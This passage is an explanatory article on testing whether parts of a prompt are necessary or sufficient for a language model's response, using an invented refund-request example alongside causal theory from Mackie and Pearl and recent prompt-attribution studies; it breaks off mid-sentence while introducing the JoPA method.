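# Necessity and sufficiency in explaining a language model's response to a prompt

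## What it means for part of a prompt to be necessary or sufficient

Researchers often explain a language model's response by tracing it to part of the prompt, and they have two common tests for this. In a removal test, they take the part out and run the model again. If the response disappears, the part is necessary for it. In a retention test, they keep the part, remove everything else they can, and run the model again. If the response remains, the part is sufficient for it.

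"The model refused because of this sentence" could mean that the sentence was necessary for the refusal or that it was sufficient, and tests for the two can pick out different parts of the same prompt. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In one task, the model matched a client, described by 18 profile fields, to one of 13 advisors. In the other, it rated a user's prompt for risk on a scale from 1 to 5. To measure necessity, the team changed or deleted one factor in the full input. To measure sufficiency, they kept one factor and masked or deleted the other changeable ones. Each model also named three factors as its strongest influences. Ranking those factors by necessity and by sufficiency gave orders that only partly agreed. The correlation between the two orders, where 1 would mean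 full agreement, ranged across models from 0.18 to 0.35 in the advisor task and from 0.38 to 0.87 in the risk task. The comparison covers only factors that the models named, so it doesn't show how far the tests diverge over the rest of the input.

*Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation* (2021), a paper on chatbots, gives the practical reason to do more than remove words from a prompt. Removal can show that the words were crucial to a reply, but not that they would have determined it by themselves.

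### Retained sets and response scores

Both tests begin by dividing the prompt into parts. A part is a unit that the investigator removes or keeps as a whole: a token (one of the word fragments in which a model reads text), a word, a sentence or a document. Write N for the set of all parts and S for the retained set, the parts that stay in. The response score v(S) is a number for how strongly the model still shows the response when only S is kept. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so a natural score is a rate over repeated runs: v(S) = 0.9 if 90 runs out of 100 give the response. (Some papers write S for the removed parts. What they call the score of S is then v(N \ S), the score of everything except S.)

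Calling the response "present" or "absent" takes a threshold t. The response is present when v(S) is at least t. Then:

- part i is **necessary** if v(N) ≥ t but v(N \ {i}) < t: the full prompt gives the response, and the prompt without i does not;
- part i is **sufficient** if v({i}) ≥ t: the response is there with i alone.

The sufficiency claim is informative only if v(∅), the score with every removable part gone, is below t. Otherwise the model gives the response without any of those parts, so the sufficiency of i doesn't explain it.

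Both definitions use the same function v but evaluate it on different prompts. Necessity depends on how v changes when the part is removed from the full prompt, and sufficiency on how v changes when the part is added to an empty one. A part can have a large effect in one case and none in the other, because its effect depends on what else is in the prompt.

### A refund request in four sentences

An invented example, with invented numbers, makes this concrete. A shop has a language model decide on refund requests. The instruction "Reply REFUND or HOLD" is always in the prompt. The removable parts are four sentences:

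- A: "The parcel never arrived"
- B: "The courier confirms it was lost"
- C: "Refunds are frozen this week"
- D: "The freeze does not apply to lost parcels"

The response to explain is REFUND. The model gives it 90% of the time when the retained sentences satisfy "(A or B) and (not C, or D)", meaning there is some evidence of a lost parcel and either no freeze or an exemption from it. Otherwise, the model gives it 10% of the time. The four parts make 2⁴ = 16 possible retained sets, nine of which produce the response at a threshold of 50%.

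| Retained set S | v(S) | REFUND present? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | no |
| A | 90% | yes |
| B | 90% | yes |
| C | 10% | no |
| D | 10% | no |
| A, B | 90% | yes |
| A, C | 10% | no |
| A, D | 90% | yes |
| B, C | 10% | no |
| B, D | 90% | yes |
| C, D | 10% | no |
| A, B, C | 10% | no |
| A, B, D | 90% | yes |
| A, C, D | 90% | yes |
| B, C, D | 90% | yes |
| A, B, C, D | 90% | yes |

Removing only A, B or C from the prompt in the bottom row leaves the rate at 90%, but removing only D lowers it to 10%, so D is the only necessary part. Adding either A or B alone to the prompt in the top row raises the rate to 90%, while adding C or D alone leaves it at 10%. A and B are therefore each sufficient, and C and D are not.

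No sentence passes both tests. Either A or B is enough without the other, so removing just one of them doesn't lower the rate. D matters in the full prompt because it cancels C. Without C to cancel or a lost parcel to refund, D has no effect. C fails both tests but still affects the response, since adding it to A alone lowers the rate from 90% to 10%. This means v is not monotone, because keeping more of the prompt can lower the score.

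Averaging over the whole table doesn't distinguish A from D, because six of the eight rows that contain A show the response, and so do six of the eight that contain D. The two sentences differ only in which rows fail: {A, C} and {A, B, C} for A, and {D} and {C, D} for D.

### Patterns with two parts

The same table contains simpler cases, in which two of the four sentences vary and each of the other two is either always in the prompt or always left out.

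| Pattern | Sentences varied | Held fixed | Neither kept | Only the one named first | Only the other | Both kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | A and B | C out, D out | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Both are needed | A and D | B out, C in | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| One does all the work | A and D | B out, C out | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

If either of two parts of a prompt is enough to produce the response, each part is sufficient and neither is necessary. An investigator who only removes parts one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. If both parts are needed, each is necessary and neither is sufficient, and an investigator who only runs retention tests, keeping one part at a time, will miss both. If the response depends on only one part, that part is both necessary and sufficient, the other is neither, and both tests lead to the same conclusion.

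The table lists A and D twice, once with the freeze sentence C fixed in the prompt and once without it. With C, D is necessary and A is not sufficient. Without C, D has no effect and A is sufficient. Anyone who claims that a part is necessary or sufficient therefore has to say what stayed in the prompt throughout. Pawar and colleagues kept the advisor pool in the prompt for one task and the base request for the other, and they describe their sufficiency scores as relative to that fixed context.

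### Why the rule from logic fails for causes

Readers who have taken a logic course may expect necessity and sufficiency to be more closely connected. In propositional logic, x is sufficient for y when "if x, then y" is true, and x is necessary for y when "if y, then x" is true. So x is necessary for y exactly when y is sufficient for x.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) calls this the "standard theory" and also discusses problems with it. To open a locked front door without force, someone has to use the key. Using the key is therefore necessary for opening the door, and by the rule, opening the door is sufficient for using the key. This works as an inference, since anyone who finds the door open and unbroken can conclude that somebody used a key. But read as a causal claim, it is backwards, because the door's opening doesn't explain why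 someone used the key.

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) applies the point to explanations of machine-learning models. If x is a necessary cause of y, it does not follow that y is a sufficient cause of x. In the refund case, D is a necessary cause of REFUND when A, B and C are present. Suppose a colleague includes D in half of the runs and shows only the answers. Anyone who sees REFUND can infer with 90% confidence that D was in the prompt, but the answer did not cause D to be there.

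The rule converts "D is necessary for REFUND" into "REFUND is sufficient for D". Even in logic, it doesn't allow the conclusion that "D is sufficient for REFUND", but people draw that conclusion when they read a removal test as proof that a sentence produces a response.

In logic, "if y, then x" is equivalent to "if not x, then not y", so either can define necessity. But the corresponding probabilities, P(x | y) and P(not y | not x), can be very different. In the longer journal version of the same work, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2022) imagine 100 loan applicants, half of them with a college degree. The bank approves 15 applicants, 5 with a degree and 10 without, so it turns down 40 of the 50 who lack one. The necessity of a degree for approval could be measured as 1/3, the share of approved applicants who have a degree, or as 4/5, the share of applicants without a degree whom the bank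 turned down. They argue for 1/3 because they consider a factor necessary to the extent that there are few ways to reach the outcome without it. On their view, 4/5 measures how far lacking a degree suffices for a refusal.

A removal test takes out part of a prompt and measures the fraction of runs, such as 4/5, in which the response then fails to appear. For a single prompt, this seems a better measure than the share of such responses that come from prompts containing the part, because that share also depends on how often the experimenter includes the part, a choice unrelated to the model. Suppose A, B and C stay in every prompt. If D is included in half of the runs, 90% of the REFUND answers come from prompts with D. If D is included in a tenth of the runs, the share falls to 50%. In both cases, the model answers HOLD in 90% of the runs without D.

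### Causes as parts of a larger sufficient condition

A combination of necessity and sufficiency may capture what people mean by a cause, even if neither does alone. In the classic proposal, *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) considers a house fire that experts blame on an electrical short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, since the house would not have caught fire if there had been nothing flammable nearby or if there had been a sprinkler in the right spot. Mackie argues that the experts mean the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a larger set of conditions, which included the presence of flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler. This set was sufficient for a fire, but other sets would have been too. He calls such a cause an INUS condition,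 an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

Formally, c is an INUS condition of a result r if there are X and Y such that "(c and X) or Y" is both necessary and sufficient for r, while neither c nor X is sufficient alone. X stands for the other conditions that must hold along with c, and Y for all the other ways of getting r.

The refund rule fits this form well if we treat 90% as REFUND and 10% as HOLD. Expanding the rule gives four minimal sufficient conditions, meaning sufficient conditions with no unnecessary parts: A without C, A with D, B without C, and B with D. Sentences A, B and D are therefore INUS conditions of REFUND, as is the absence of C, which corresponds to the missing sprinkler.

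Mackie's standard for sufficiency is stricter than the retention test. A passes the retention test because removing the rest of the prompt also removes C. But A is insufficient by Mackie's standard, because it doesn't produce the response when C is present without D. The pair {A, D} meets his standard because it produces the response whichever other parts are also kept. A set like this is robustly sufficient.

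Mackie requires more than an INUS condition for something to count as the cause of a particular event. The condition must have been present, along with the other conditions that together with it are sufficient, and every sufficient condition that doesn't contain it must have been absent. In the full prompt, D meets these requirements, because the only two sufficient conditions without D need C to be absent, and C is present. A does not, because B with D is also sufficient and is present. B fails for the same reason. So D caused the refund, and the two sentences about the lost parcel did not. Many readers will find this odd, because the model answers HOLD when both are removed. Mackie allows that in special cases a cause is not even a nonredundant condition, and two reports of one lost parcel may be such a case.

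Mackie points out that a "necessary" part in the INUS formula only has to be nonredundant. The rest of its set would not be sufficient without it, but something else might have taken its place. In "A with D", for example, B could replace A.

Current work on prompts sometimes misses this distinction. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) presents a program that shortens the worked examples in a prompt by cutting out pieces. It keeps a cut whenever the model's output stays equivalent, and stops when no single remaining piece can be removed. Across six models it removed 65.3% of the characters on average. The paper calls the result the prompt's "minimal necessary subset". That subset is sufficient, and each piece is needed within it, but a piece may not be necessary in the full prompt. On the refund request, the same procedure would split the four sentences into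 halves, find that {A, B} still gives REFUND, split again and stop at {A}. Yet A is not necessary in the full prompt, and D, the only sentence that is, would be removed in the first cut.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Mackie's conditions are all-or-nothing, and language models rarely are. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced graded versions of both notions, and Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, work out what data can reveal about them. Let x mean that the supposed cause is present and y that the response occurs, with x′ and y′ for their absence. A subscript marks an intervention, so that $y_x$ means "y would occur if someone made x the case". The probability of necessity is

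$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$$

In words: given that the cause was present and the response did occur, how probable is it that the response would not have occurred without the cause? The probability of sufficiency is

$$PS = P(y_x \mid x', y')$$

This is the probability that introducing the cause would have produced the response, given that both were absent.

Suppose Alice took an aspirin and her headache is gone. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that she would still have the headache without the aspirin. If Bob took nothing and his head still hurts, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an aspirin would have cured him. A plaintiff needs a high PN because he has to prove that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's act. A policy maker who wants to know what a chemical would do to people not yet exposed needs PS. According to Tian and Pearl,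 PS assesses whether there is an active process that can produce the effect, while PN emphasises the absence of other processes that could explain it.

Both quantities concern individual cases, and here lies the difficulty. Would this very run, which gave REFUND with D in the prompt, have given HOLD without it? Nobody observes both outcomes of one run. What the investigator has is two rates: p, the rate of the response with the part in, and q, the rate with the part out. As long as nothing else influences both the presence of the part and the response, which holds when the investigator decides what goes in, the rates confine the probabilities to a range:

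$$\frac{\max(0,\,p-q)}{p} \le PN \le \frac{\min(p,\,1-q)}{p}$$

$$\frac{\max(0,\,p-q)}{1-q} \le PS \le \frac{\min(p,\,1-q)}{1-q}$$

The lower bound on PN is the drop in the rate when the part is removed, divided by the rate with the part present. The lower bound on PS is the rise in the rate when the part is added, divided by one minus the rate without the part.

As in the two tests, PN here refers to removing a part from the full prompt, and PS to adding it to the empty prompt. Removing D lowers the rate from 90% to 10%, so its PN is between 0.89 and 1. Adding D leaves the rate at 10%, so its PS is at most 0.11. For A, PN is at most 0.11 and PS is at least 0.89.

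Pearl's definition of PS does not require an empty prompt, though. With A, B and C all in place, D has p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, so its PS is also at least 0.89. A high "probability of sufficiency" for a sentence may therefore have little to do with a retention test, and readers should check what else was in the prompt.

If adding the part never turns a REFUND into a HOLD in any single run, each range shrinks to its lower limit, which is 8/9 for D in the full prompt. Rates alone can't confirm this assumption, because a rise from 10% to 90% is possible even if adding the part turns a REFUND into a HOLD in a few runs.

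How closely do the two probabilities constrain each other? Tian and Pearl show that neither determines the other, though they are not wholly independent. What ties them together is PNS, the probability that the response would occur with the cause and would fail to occur without it:

$$PNS = P(x,y)\,PN + P(x',y')\,PS$$

The formula weights PN by how often the cause and response occur together, weights PS by how often both are absent, and adds the results. *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) applies necessity and sufficiency to the worked examples that people put in prompts. An example is sufficient for another question if adding it lets the model answer that question correctly, and necessary if the correct answer depends on keeping it in the prompt. Again, knowing one of the two is not enough to work out the other.

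### The link between the tests for sets of parts

Both tests extend to groups of parts. A sufficient set is a set S that produces the response when all other removable parts are removed, so that v(S) ≥ t. A breaking set is a set R whose joint removal from the full prompt makes the response disappear, so that v(N \ R) < t. Either kind is minimal if none of its proper subsets has the same property, though another set of the same kind may have fewer parts.

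Removing a set R breaks the response exactly when the remaining set, N \ R, is not sufficient, because both conditions depend on the same number, v(N \ R). For example, removing A and B leaves {C, D}, which scores 10%, so {A, B} is a breaking set and {C, D} is not sufficient. Removing A and C leaves {B, D}, which scores 90%, so {A, C} is not a breaking set and {B, D} is sufficient.

The seven rows of the refund table in which the response is absent therefore correspond to seven breaking sets, which an investigator can list from the completed table without further runs. The minimal breaking sets are {D} and {A, B}. The minimal sufficient sets are {A} and {B}.

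Whether a set is necessary depends on whether its complement is sufficient, not on whether the set itself is. Removing D breaks the response, which shows that {A, B, C} is not sufficient but does not determine v({D}). Watson and colleagues similarly interpret PN as the sufficiency of the negated factor for the alternative outcome. In this example, removing D while keeping A, B and C is enough to get HOLD. To learn whether including D is enough to get REFUND without the other three sentences, the investigator has to run that prompt.

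## Choosing the response to explain, the parts to vary and the way to remove them

Before running any prompt, an investigator has to choose a response score, divide the prompt into parts and decide what removing a part means. These choices can change which part appears important. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that a score for part of the input has no fixed meaning until the investigator states which number it explains, which output that number belongs to, how the model generates the output, what stays fixed and which features can receive credit. Nguyen calls this statement an attribution contract.

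### Scores for the response

If the response is a single label, such as REFUND, the most direct score is the probability the model assigns to it. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, converts the logits into probabilities, and draws the next token from them. When REFUND is one token, a single run gives its exact probability. Repeated runs would approach the same rate if the sampling settings leave the probabilities unchanged. When a service returns only text, as many commercial ones do, the investigator has to estimate the rate by running the prompt many times and counting how often REFUND appears.

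The logit, the probability and its logarithm can give different results for the same token. Removing a sentence might raise the logit of REFUND but raise that of HOLD even more, so the probability of REFUND falls. Log-probability measures ratios, so a fall from 90% to 9% and a fall from 1% to 0.1% both lower it by 2.3. An investigator who uses it can find a large effect on a response the model would almost never have given.

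Nguyen tested the choice of score on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, with 120 factual questions. The experiment used Integrated Gradients, a method that moves the input in small steps from all zeros to its actual values and adds up how strongly the score responds to each token along the way. The rankings of the prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. But in tests that remove one whole part at a time, probability and log-probability always put the parts in the same order, because whichever removal leaves the lower probability also leaves the lower log-probability. The two can disagree again when an investigator averages over several retained sets.

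For a response longer than one token, a common score is the log-probability of the original text. The investigator gives the model the reduced prompt, followed by the response it gave to the full prompt, and reads off the probability of each response token in turn. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average the logarithms:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,x_S)$$

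Here $x_S$ is the prompt with only S kept, and $y_1$ to $y_\ell$ are the tokens of the original response.

This score has no sampling noise, but it applies to one exact wording, and averaging over a long response can make a change of decision look small. Suppose the model answers REFUND and adds nine tokens of explanation. Removing D lowers the probability of the first token from 90% to 10%, so its log-probability falls by 2.2. The other nine tokens may be as probable as before, since they follow REFUND in either case, and the average log-probability then falls by only 0.22. If the investigator generates a new response instead, the model will answer HOLD in most runs. Nguyen treats re-scoring the original text and generating a new one as answers to different questions.

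Without access to probabilities, an investigator can measure how similar the new response is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried five such measures, including the similarity of the two texts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and a separate model's estimate of the odds that the original entails the new text. For a summarisation model, the rankings of input parts based on these measures correlated at 0.68 to 0.95 with one another, but at only 0.43 to 0.58 with the ranking based on log-probability. The team recommends log-probability where it is available, because its rankings also did well when judged by other measures.

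In their user study of 88 machine-learning practitioners, however, 57% thought a similarity measure called BERTScore explained the model better, while 35% chose log-probability. This result reflects how convincing the explanations looked, which may differ from how well they matched the model's behaviour. Similarity measures can also miss a reversed decision, because "We can refund this order" and "We cannot refund this order" are nearly the same text.

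For claims about behaviour, the best measure is how often the behaviour occurs across sampled runs, because a refusal counts as a refusal however the model words it. Researchers still have to define what counts. Pawar and colleagues counted any change in the 1-to-5 risk score as a changed output, so a move from 5 to 4 counted the same as a move from 5 to 1. They also ran each altered input only three times, at temperature 0, where the model picks the most probable token at every step. At that setting, if removing a sentence lowers the probability of REFUND from 90% to 60%, the sentence seems to have no effect, because REFUND is still the most probable answer.

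### How many runs a rate needs

A rate counted over n independent runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where p is the true rate. At a rate of 90%, that is 0.067 with 20 runs and 0.03 with 100. When an investigator compares two prompts, both rates contribute error. If the true rates are 0.9 and 0.8, the difference between the measured rates has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1 + 0.8\times 0.2}{n}} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

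| Runs per prompt | Standard error of a 90% rate | Standard error of the difference | Chance of telling 0.9 from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.067 | 0.112 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.050 | 52% |
| 200 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 81% |

The last column gives the approximate chance that a conventional test at the 5% level detects the difference. With 100 runs of each prompt, an investigator would miss the difference about half the time. With 20 runs of each, the weaker prompt matches or beats the stronger one in a quarter of comparisons.

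The refund example needs far fewer runs because its rates, 90% and 10%, are more than eight standard errors apart with just 20 runs of each prompt. Rates close to the threshold are harder to classify. Even with 100 runs, a retained set with a true rate of 55% falls below a 50% threshold in about 13% of attempts, and the investigator would then record the response as absent. In a long prompt, someone who removes 50 irrelevant sentences one at a time and tests each at the 5% level should expect two or three to appear to have an effect by chance.

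### The size of the parts

If the parts of the refund request were its 23 words instead of its four sentences, there would be 2²³, or about 8.4 million, retained sets instead of 16. Larger parts require fewer runs and keep the text readable. Deleting a single word can also reverse a sentence's meaning when the investigator only meant to remove information. For example, deleting "not" from D leaves "The freeze does apply to lost parcels", and deleting "never" from A leaves "The parcel arrived".

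Another drawback of tokens is that their boundaries depend on the model's vocabulary. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) scored a prompt with the headings "Passage" and "Question". The models split "Passage" into two tokens and kept "Question" whole, and "Question" received the higher score. This suggests that splitting caused the difference in scores but doesn't prove it, because the two words also differ in meaning.

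Smaller parts locate an effect more precisely. Monteiro Paes and colleagues get some of that precision with less computation by first scoring large parts, such as sentences, and then splitting only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. This method can miss relevant words in sentences that score low. In the refund request, removing one sentence at a time would identify only D, so the investigator would never examine the words of A and B.

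Investigators usually keep some text in every prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest leaving punctuation, prompt templates and system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) out of the attribution. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, excludes the chat template, the formatting that marks whose turn it is. Excluding text is reasonable when nobody would think of it as a cause, but a system prompt may contain the policy that led to a refusal. If the investigator leaves the system prompt out of N, no test will find that policy. In Nguyen's experiment, the system prompt received 10% of the total attribution and the chat template 36%. Much of the template's share went to the marker that opens the sequence, which receives attribution even though it carries no content.

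### Whether the model's own text counts as a part

A language model generates each token from the prompt and its own earlier output, so that output could also count as a part to vary. When Nguyen included it, the generated text received 29% of the attribution on average, slightly more than the question, at 25%. Nguyen then held the generated text fixed, so that it still influenced the model but could not receive any attribution, and ranked the prompt tokens again. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the overlap between their top five tokens was only 0.56.

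Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but its meaning comes from "black". If most of the attribution falls on the words that the model had just written, someone debugging a false claim in a summary may conclude that the source document played no part. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The percentages come from one small model, answers of at most 16 tokens and a single attribution method, and they could be very different for other models, longer answers or other methods.

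The choice matters more for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Tracing the Evidence* holds the generated tokens fixed because it sets out to explain the reasoning. In a removal test on the prompt, the same choice can mislead. Suppose the model wrote "the freeze does not apply to lost parcels, so a refund is due" before it answered REFUND. If the investigator removes D from the prompt but keeps this reasoning, the model will probably still answer REFUND, and D will seem unnecessary. To learn whether D was necessary for the response as a whole, the investigator has to discard the reasoning and let the model start again.

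### Four ways to remove a part

An investigator can delete a part, cover it with a placeholder, replace it with contrasting content or replace it with random alternatives. Each method answers a different counterfactual question. For sentence D, they would work like this:

| Method | What stands in place of D | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Would the model refund if nobody had mentioned an exemption? |
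| Placeholder | "UNKNOWN" | Would it refund if the prompt showed that something was missing? |
| Contrast | "The freeze also applies to lost parcels" | Would it refund if the prompt ruled out an exemption? |
| Random replacement | Sentences that might plausibly stand there | How often would it refund, averaged over what else the prompt might have said? |

The 16 rows of the refund table cover only deletion. Deleting A from the full prompt has no effect, because B remains. But if we replace A with "The parcel arrived on Monday", the new sentence contradicts B, and the model might well answer HOLD. A could therefore count as necessary under replacement even though it is unnecessary under deletion.

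Deletion suits text that the writer could have left out, but form fields normally hold some value, so contrast suits them better. Pawar and colleagues chose their main necessity tests on this basis. They deleted whole segments from the risk prompts and gave the client fields different values.

Random replacement requires a decision about which alternatives to include and how to weight them. Shilpika and colleagues take both from the model itself, one token at a time. They compare the probability of the original response r under the real prompt with its average probability over every token w that could stand in the same position:

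$$\text{score} = \log \frac{P(r \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_w P(r \mid \text{prompt with } w)\;P(w \mid \text{rest of the prompt})}$$

The second factor in the sum gives likely alternatives more weight. The score is negative when those alternatives support the response better than the original token does. Computing the score requires the model's probabilities and a pass through the whole vocabulary for each position. The team applied the method to eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

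The average over likely replacements can differ a lot from the result of deletion. Suppose a quarter of the sentences that might replace D also exempt lost parcels. The average REFUND rate is then 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%, while deletion gives 10%. If the rest of the prompt nearly implies a part, the likely replacements mostly restate it, and the part's score is close to zero even when deleting it would change the response.

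### How much the removal method changes the result

Pawar and colleagues compared blanking with contrast on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the advisor task, they changed the three client fields that each model had named as its strongest influences. For contrast, they moved values such as age and income to the opposite end of the scale, flipped yes-or-no fields and replaced free text with the alternative that shared the fewest words with it. For blanking, they replaced each value with "UNKNOWN". The table gives mean necessity, the share of trials in which the recommended advisor changed.

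| Field's place in the model's own ranking | Contrasting value | Blanked value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.615 | 0.531 |
| Second | 0.438 | 0.335 |
| Third | 0.322 | 0.254 |

Both methods ranked the three places in the same order, but blanking gave values 14% to 24% lower. A change of method may therefore alter the values without altering the ranking.

The team also tried substitutes that keep most of the original meaning, using a separate set of inputs. In the advisor task, necessity for the first-ranked field was 0.573 with a contrasting value and 0.412 with a similar one. In the risk task, necessity for the first-ranked factor fell from 0.706 to 0.311 when they replaced a segment with another expression of the same kind of risk. Under this substitution, necessity was nearly the same for the second and third factors, at 0.331 and 0.307. So the models changed their risk score in about three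 in ten trials even though the kind of risk stayed the same. Some of the 0.706 may reflect sensitivity to wording, which an investigator can estimate by including paraphrases as a control.

For the advisor task, the main study removed parts differently in its two tests. The necessity test used contrasting values, while the sufficiency test put "UNKNOWN" in the other 17 fields. The rule that a set is breaking exactly when the remaining parts are not sufficient holds only if both tests remove parts in the same way. The difference in method may be one reason the necessity and sufficiency rankings agreed less in this task than in the risk task, where both tests used deletion.

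### Prompts unlike the training data

Removing parts of a prompt can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data. The response may then reflect the strangeness of the text rather than the loss of information. During training, a language model typically predicts each token from the complete text before it, so it isn't trained to handle text with gaps.

Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) explain the problem in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, which searches for small sets of words that are enough for a prediction. Take a three-word text whose second word is missing. A consistent prediction of the third word would average over all possible second words, weighting each by its probability:

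$$p(y_3 \mid y_1) = \sum_k p(y_3 \mid y_1,\, y_2 = k)\;p(y_2 = k \mid y_1)$$

Random replacement approximates this average, whereas running the model on the incomplete text does not and can give a very different result. When GPT-2, a model from 2019, received only the word "the" at any position except the first, its top prediction for the next word was another "the". Fine-tuning the model with word dropout, which means training it on texts with random words missing, stopped the repetition.

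This case is old, and it is special because Vafa and colleagues kept the word's original position number, as if there were a gap before it. When someone deletes a sentence and sends the shorter prompt to a chat model, the remaining tokens get new position numbers, so there is no such gap. Chat models also receive many short and fragmentary messages, so a prompt with one sentence missing may not be unusual for them, though this needs testing.

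Placeholders seem riskier. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) gives the example of a model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Replacing any word with a mask token produces the same input, so every word's importance depends on what the model predicts for a token it never saw in that training. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) claims instead that a mask token cancels a word's meaning without creating such artefacts. The 2021 paper's argument gives reason to doubt this for any model that has not learned from texts containing the token.

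Researchers call a systematic shift of this kind missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a brain-scan classifier that correctly reports a tumour but changes its answer to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant regions and leave the tumour visible. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that leaving image regions out of the input, which some models allow, caused much less bias than blacking them out. This favours deleting parts of a text over replacing them with placeholders, at least when the parts are whole sentences.

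Sridhar and colleagues also tested a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by replacing up to 90% of the words in medical questions with the string "UNKWORDS". Across their experiments with images, text and tables, the bias was strongly related to the share of the input they removed, so retention tests are more prone to it than tests that remove a single part. They correct for the bias by adjusting the model's output so that its predictions on damaged inputs match those on the full ones. This is a questionable target for a removal test, because removing a necessary part should stop the model from giving the answer it gave to the full prompt.

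The amount of text that remains can also distort comparisons between explanations. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a test that masks tokens at random, keeping each one with a probability equal to its importance score. The test is meant to avoid the unnatural inputs that result from removing or keeping tokens outright. If one explanation method gives tokens an average score of 0.8 and another 0.4, the first keeps twice as much text and may look better for that reason alone. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that both methods keep the same expected share of the text.

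There is less direct evidence on newer chat models. Pawar and colleagues avoided "UNKNOWN" in their main necessity test for the advisor task because they thought the marker might affect the recommendation. Their comparison doesn't show whether it did, because substituting a contrasting value is also a stronger change than leaving a blank. An investigator can check for this effect by adding a sentence to the refund request that should make no difference, such as "I ordered it on a Tuesday", and then removing it by the chosen method. If the REFUND rate falls by more than sampling error would explain, the method itself is probably changing the response.

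## Testing which parts the response depends on by removing them

In a leave-one-out test, the investigator measures the response rate on the full prompt, v(N), then removes one part i, measures the rate again and records the drop, v(N) − v(N \ {i}). The investigator puts each part back before removing the next, so each shortened prompt is missing exactly one part. A prompt with n parts takes n + 1 measurements. The test finds only the parts that are necessary on their own, so the investigator also has to remove groups of parts to find those that matter jointly.

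For the refund request, the results are:

| Removed | Still in the prompt | REFUND rate | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | A, B, C, D | 90% | |
| A | B, C, D | 90% | 0 |
| B | A, C, D | 90% | 0 |
| C | A, B, D | 90% | 0 |
| D | A, B, C | 10% | 0.8 |
| A and B | C, D | 10% | 0.8 |
| A and C | B, D | 90% | 0 |
| B and C | A, D | 90% | 0 |

Removing both the customer's claim, A, and the courier's confirmation, B, lowers the refund rate to 10%, because the prompt then contains no evidence of a lost parcel. From the single removals alone, the shop would wrongly conclude that neither had anything to do with the refund.

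The table omits the groups that an investigator looking only for minimal breaking sets can skip. Removing D alone breaks the response, so no larger group that contains D can be minimal. {A, B, C} can't be minimal either, because it contains {A, B}. Eight prompts are enough to find both minimal breaking sets, {D} and {A, B}.

This shortcut requires testing small groups before large ones. *CREDENCE* (2023), which explains search rankings, uses the same order. It looks for sentences whose removal pushes a document out of the top results, and it tries removing each sentence on its own before removing any two together. The first breaking set it finds therefore has as few sentences as possible.

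### Redundant parts

A and B carry the same information, so neither is necessary, and the drop of zero from removing A is correct. Concluding from it that the model's answer doesn't depend on the information in A would be a false negative.

The second copy of the information may come from the model's training rather than the prompt. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether removing text can show which claims in a model's answer came from the documents it was given. It measures this with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Across six models, removing one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667. Removing all the documents did somewhat better, at 0.619 to 0.751. The paper's explanation is that the model can often produce the same claim from its remaining sources or from memory, so removal has little effect whichever source it used.

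A small drop doesn't show that the model learned the information in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that makes this inference. The rule takes the drop in the log-probability of the response when each part is removed, sets negative drops to zero and divides each by the total. With k parts, it treats any part whose share is below 1/k as covered mainly by what the model learned in training. In the refund request, D has the whole total and the other three sentences have none, so the rule would attribute the loss of the parcel to the model's training, which can't have included anything about this parcel.

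### JoPA's search for tokens to mask together

Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *XPROMPT*, proposed searching directly for groups of tokens. They published the method a year later as *JoPA* (joint prompt attribution). In their example prompt, "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", removing "doctor" or "patient" alone changes little because the model can infer one from the other, and removing one word at a time ranks "his" as the most important word.

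The investigator chooses a number of tokens, k, and JoPA looks for the group R of that size whose masking most reduces the probability of the original response y:

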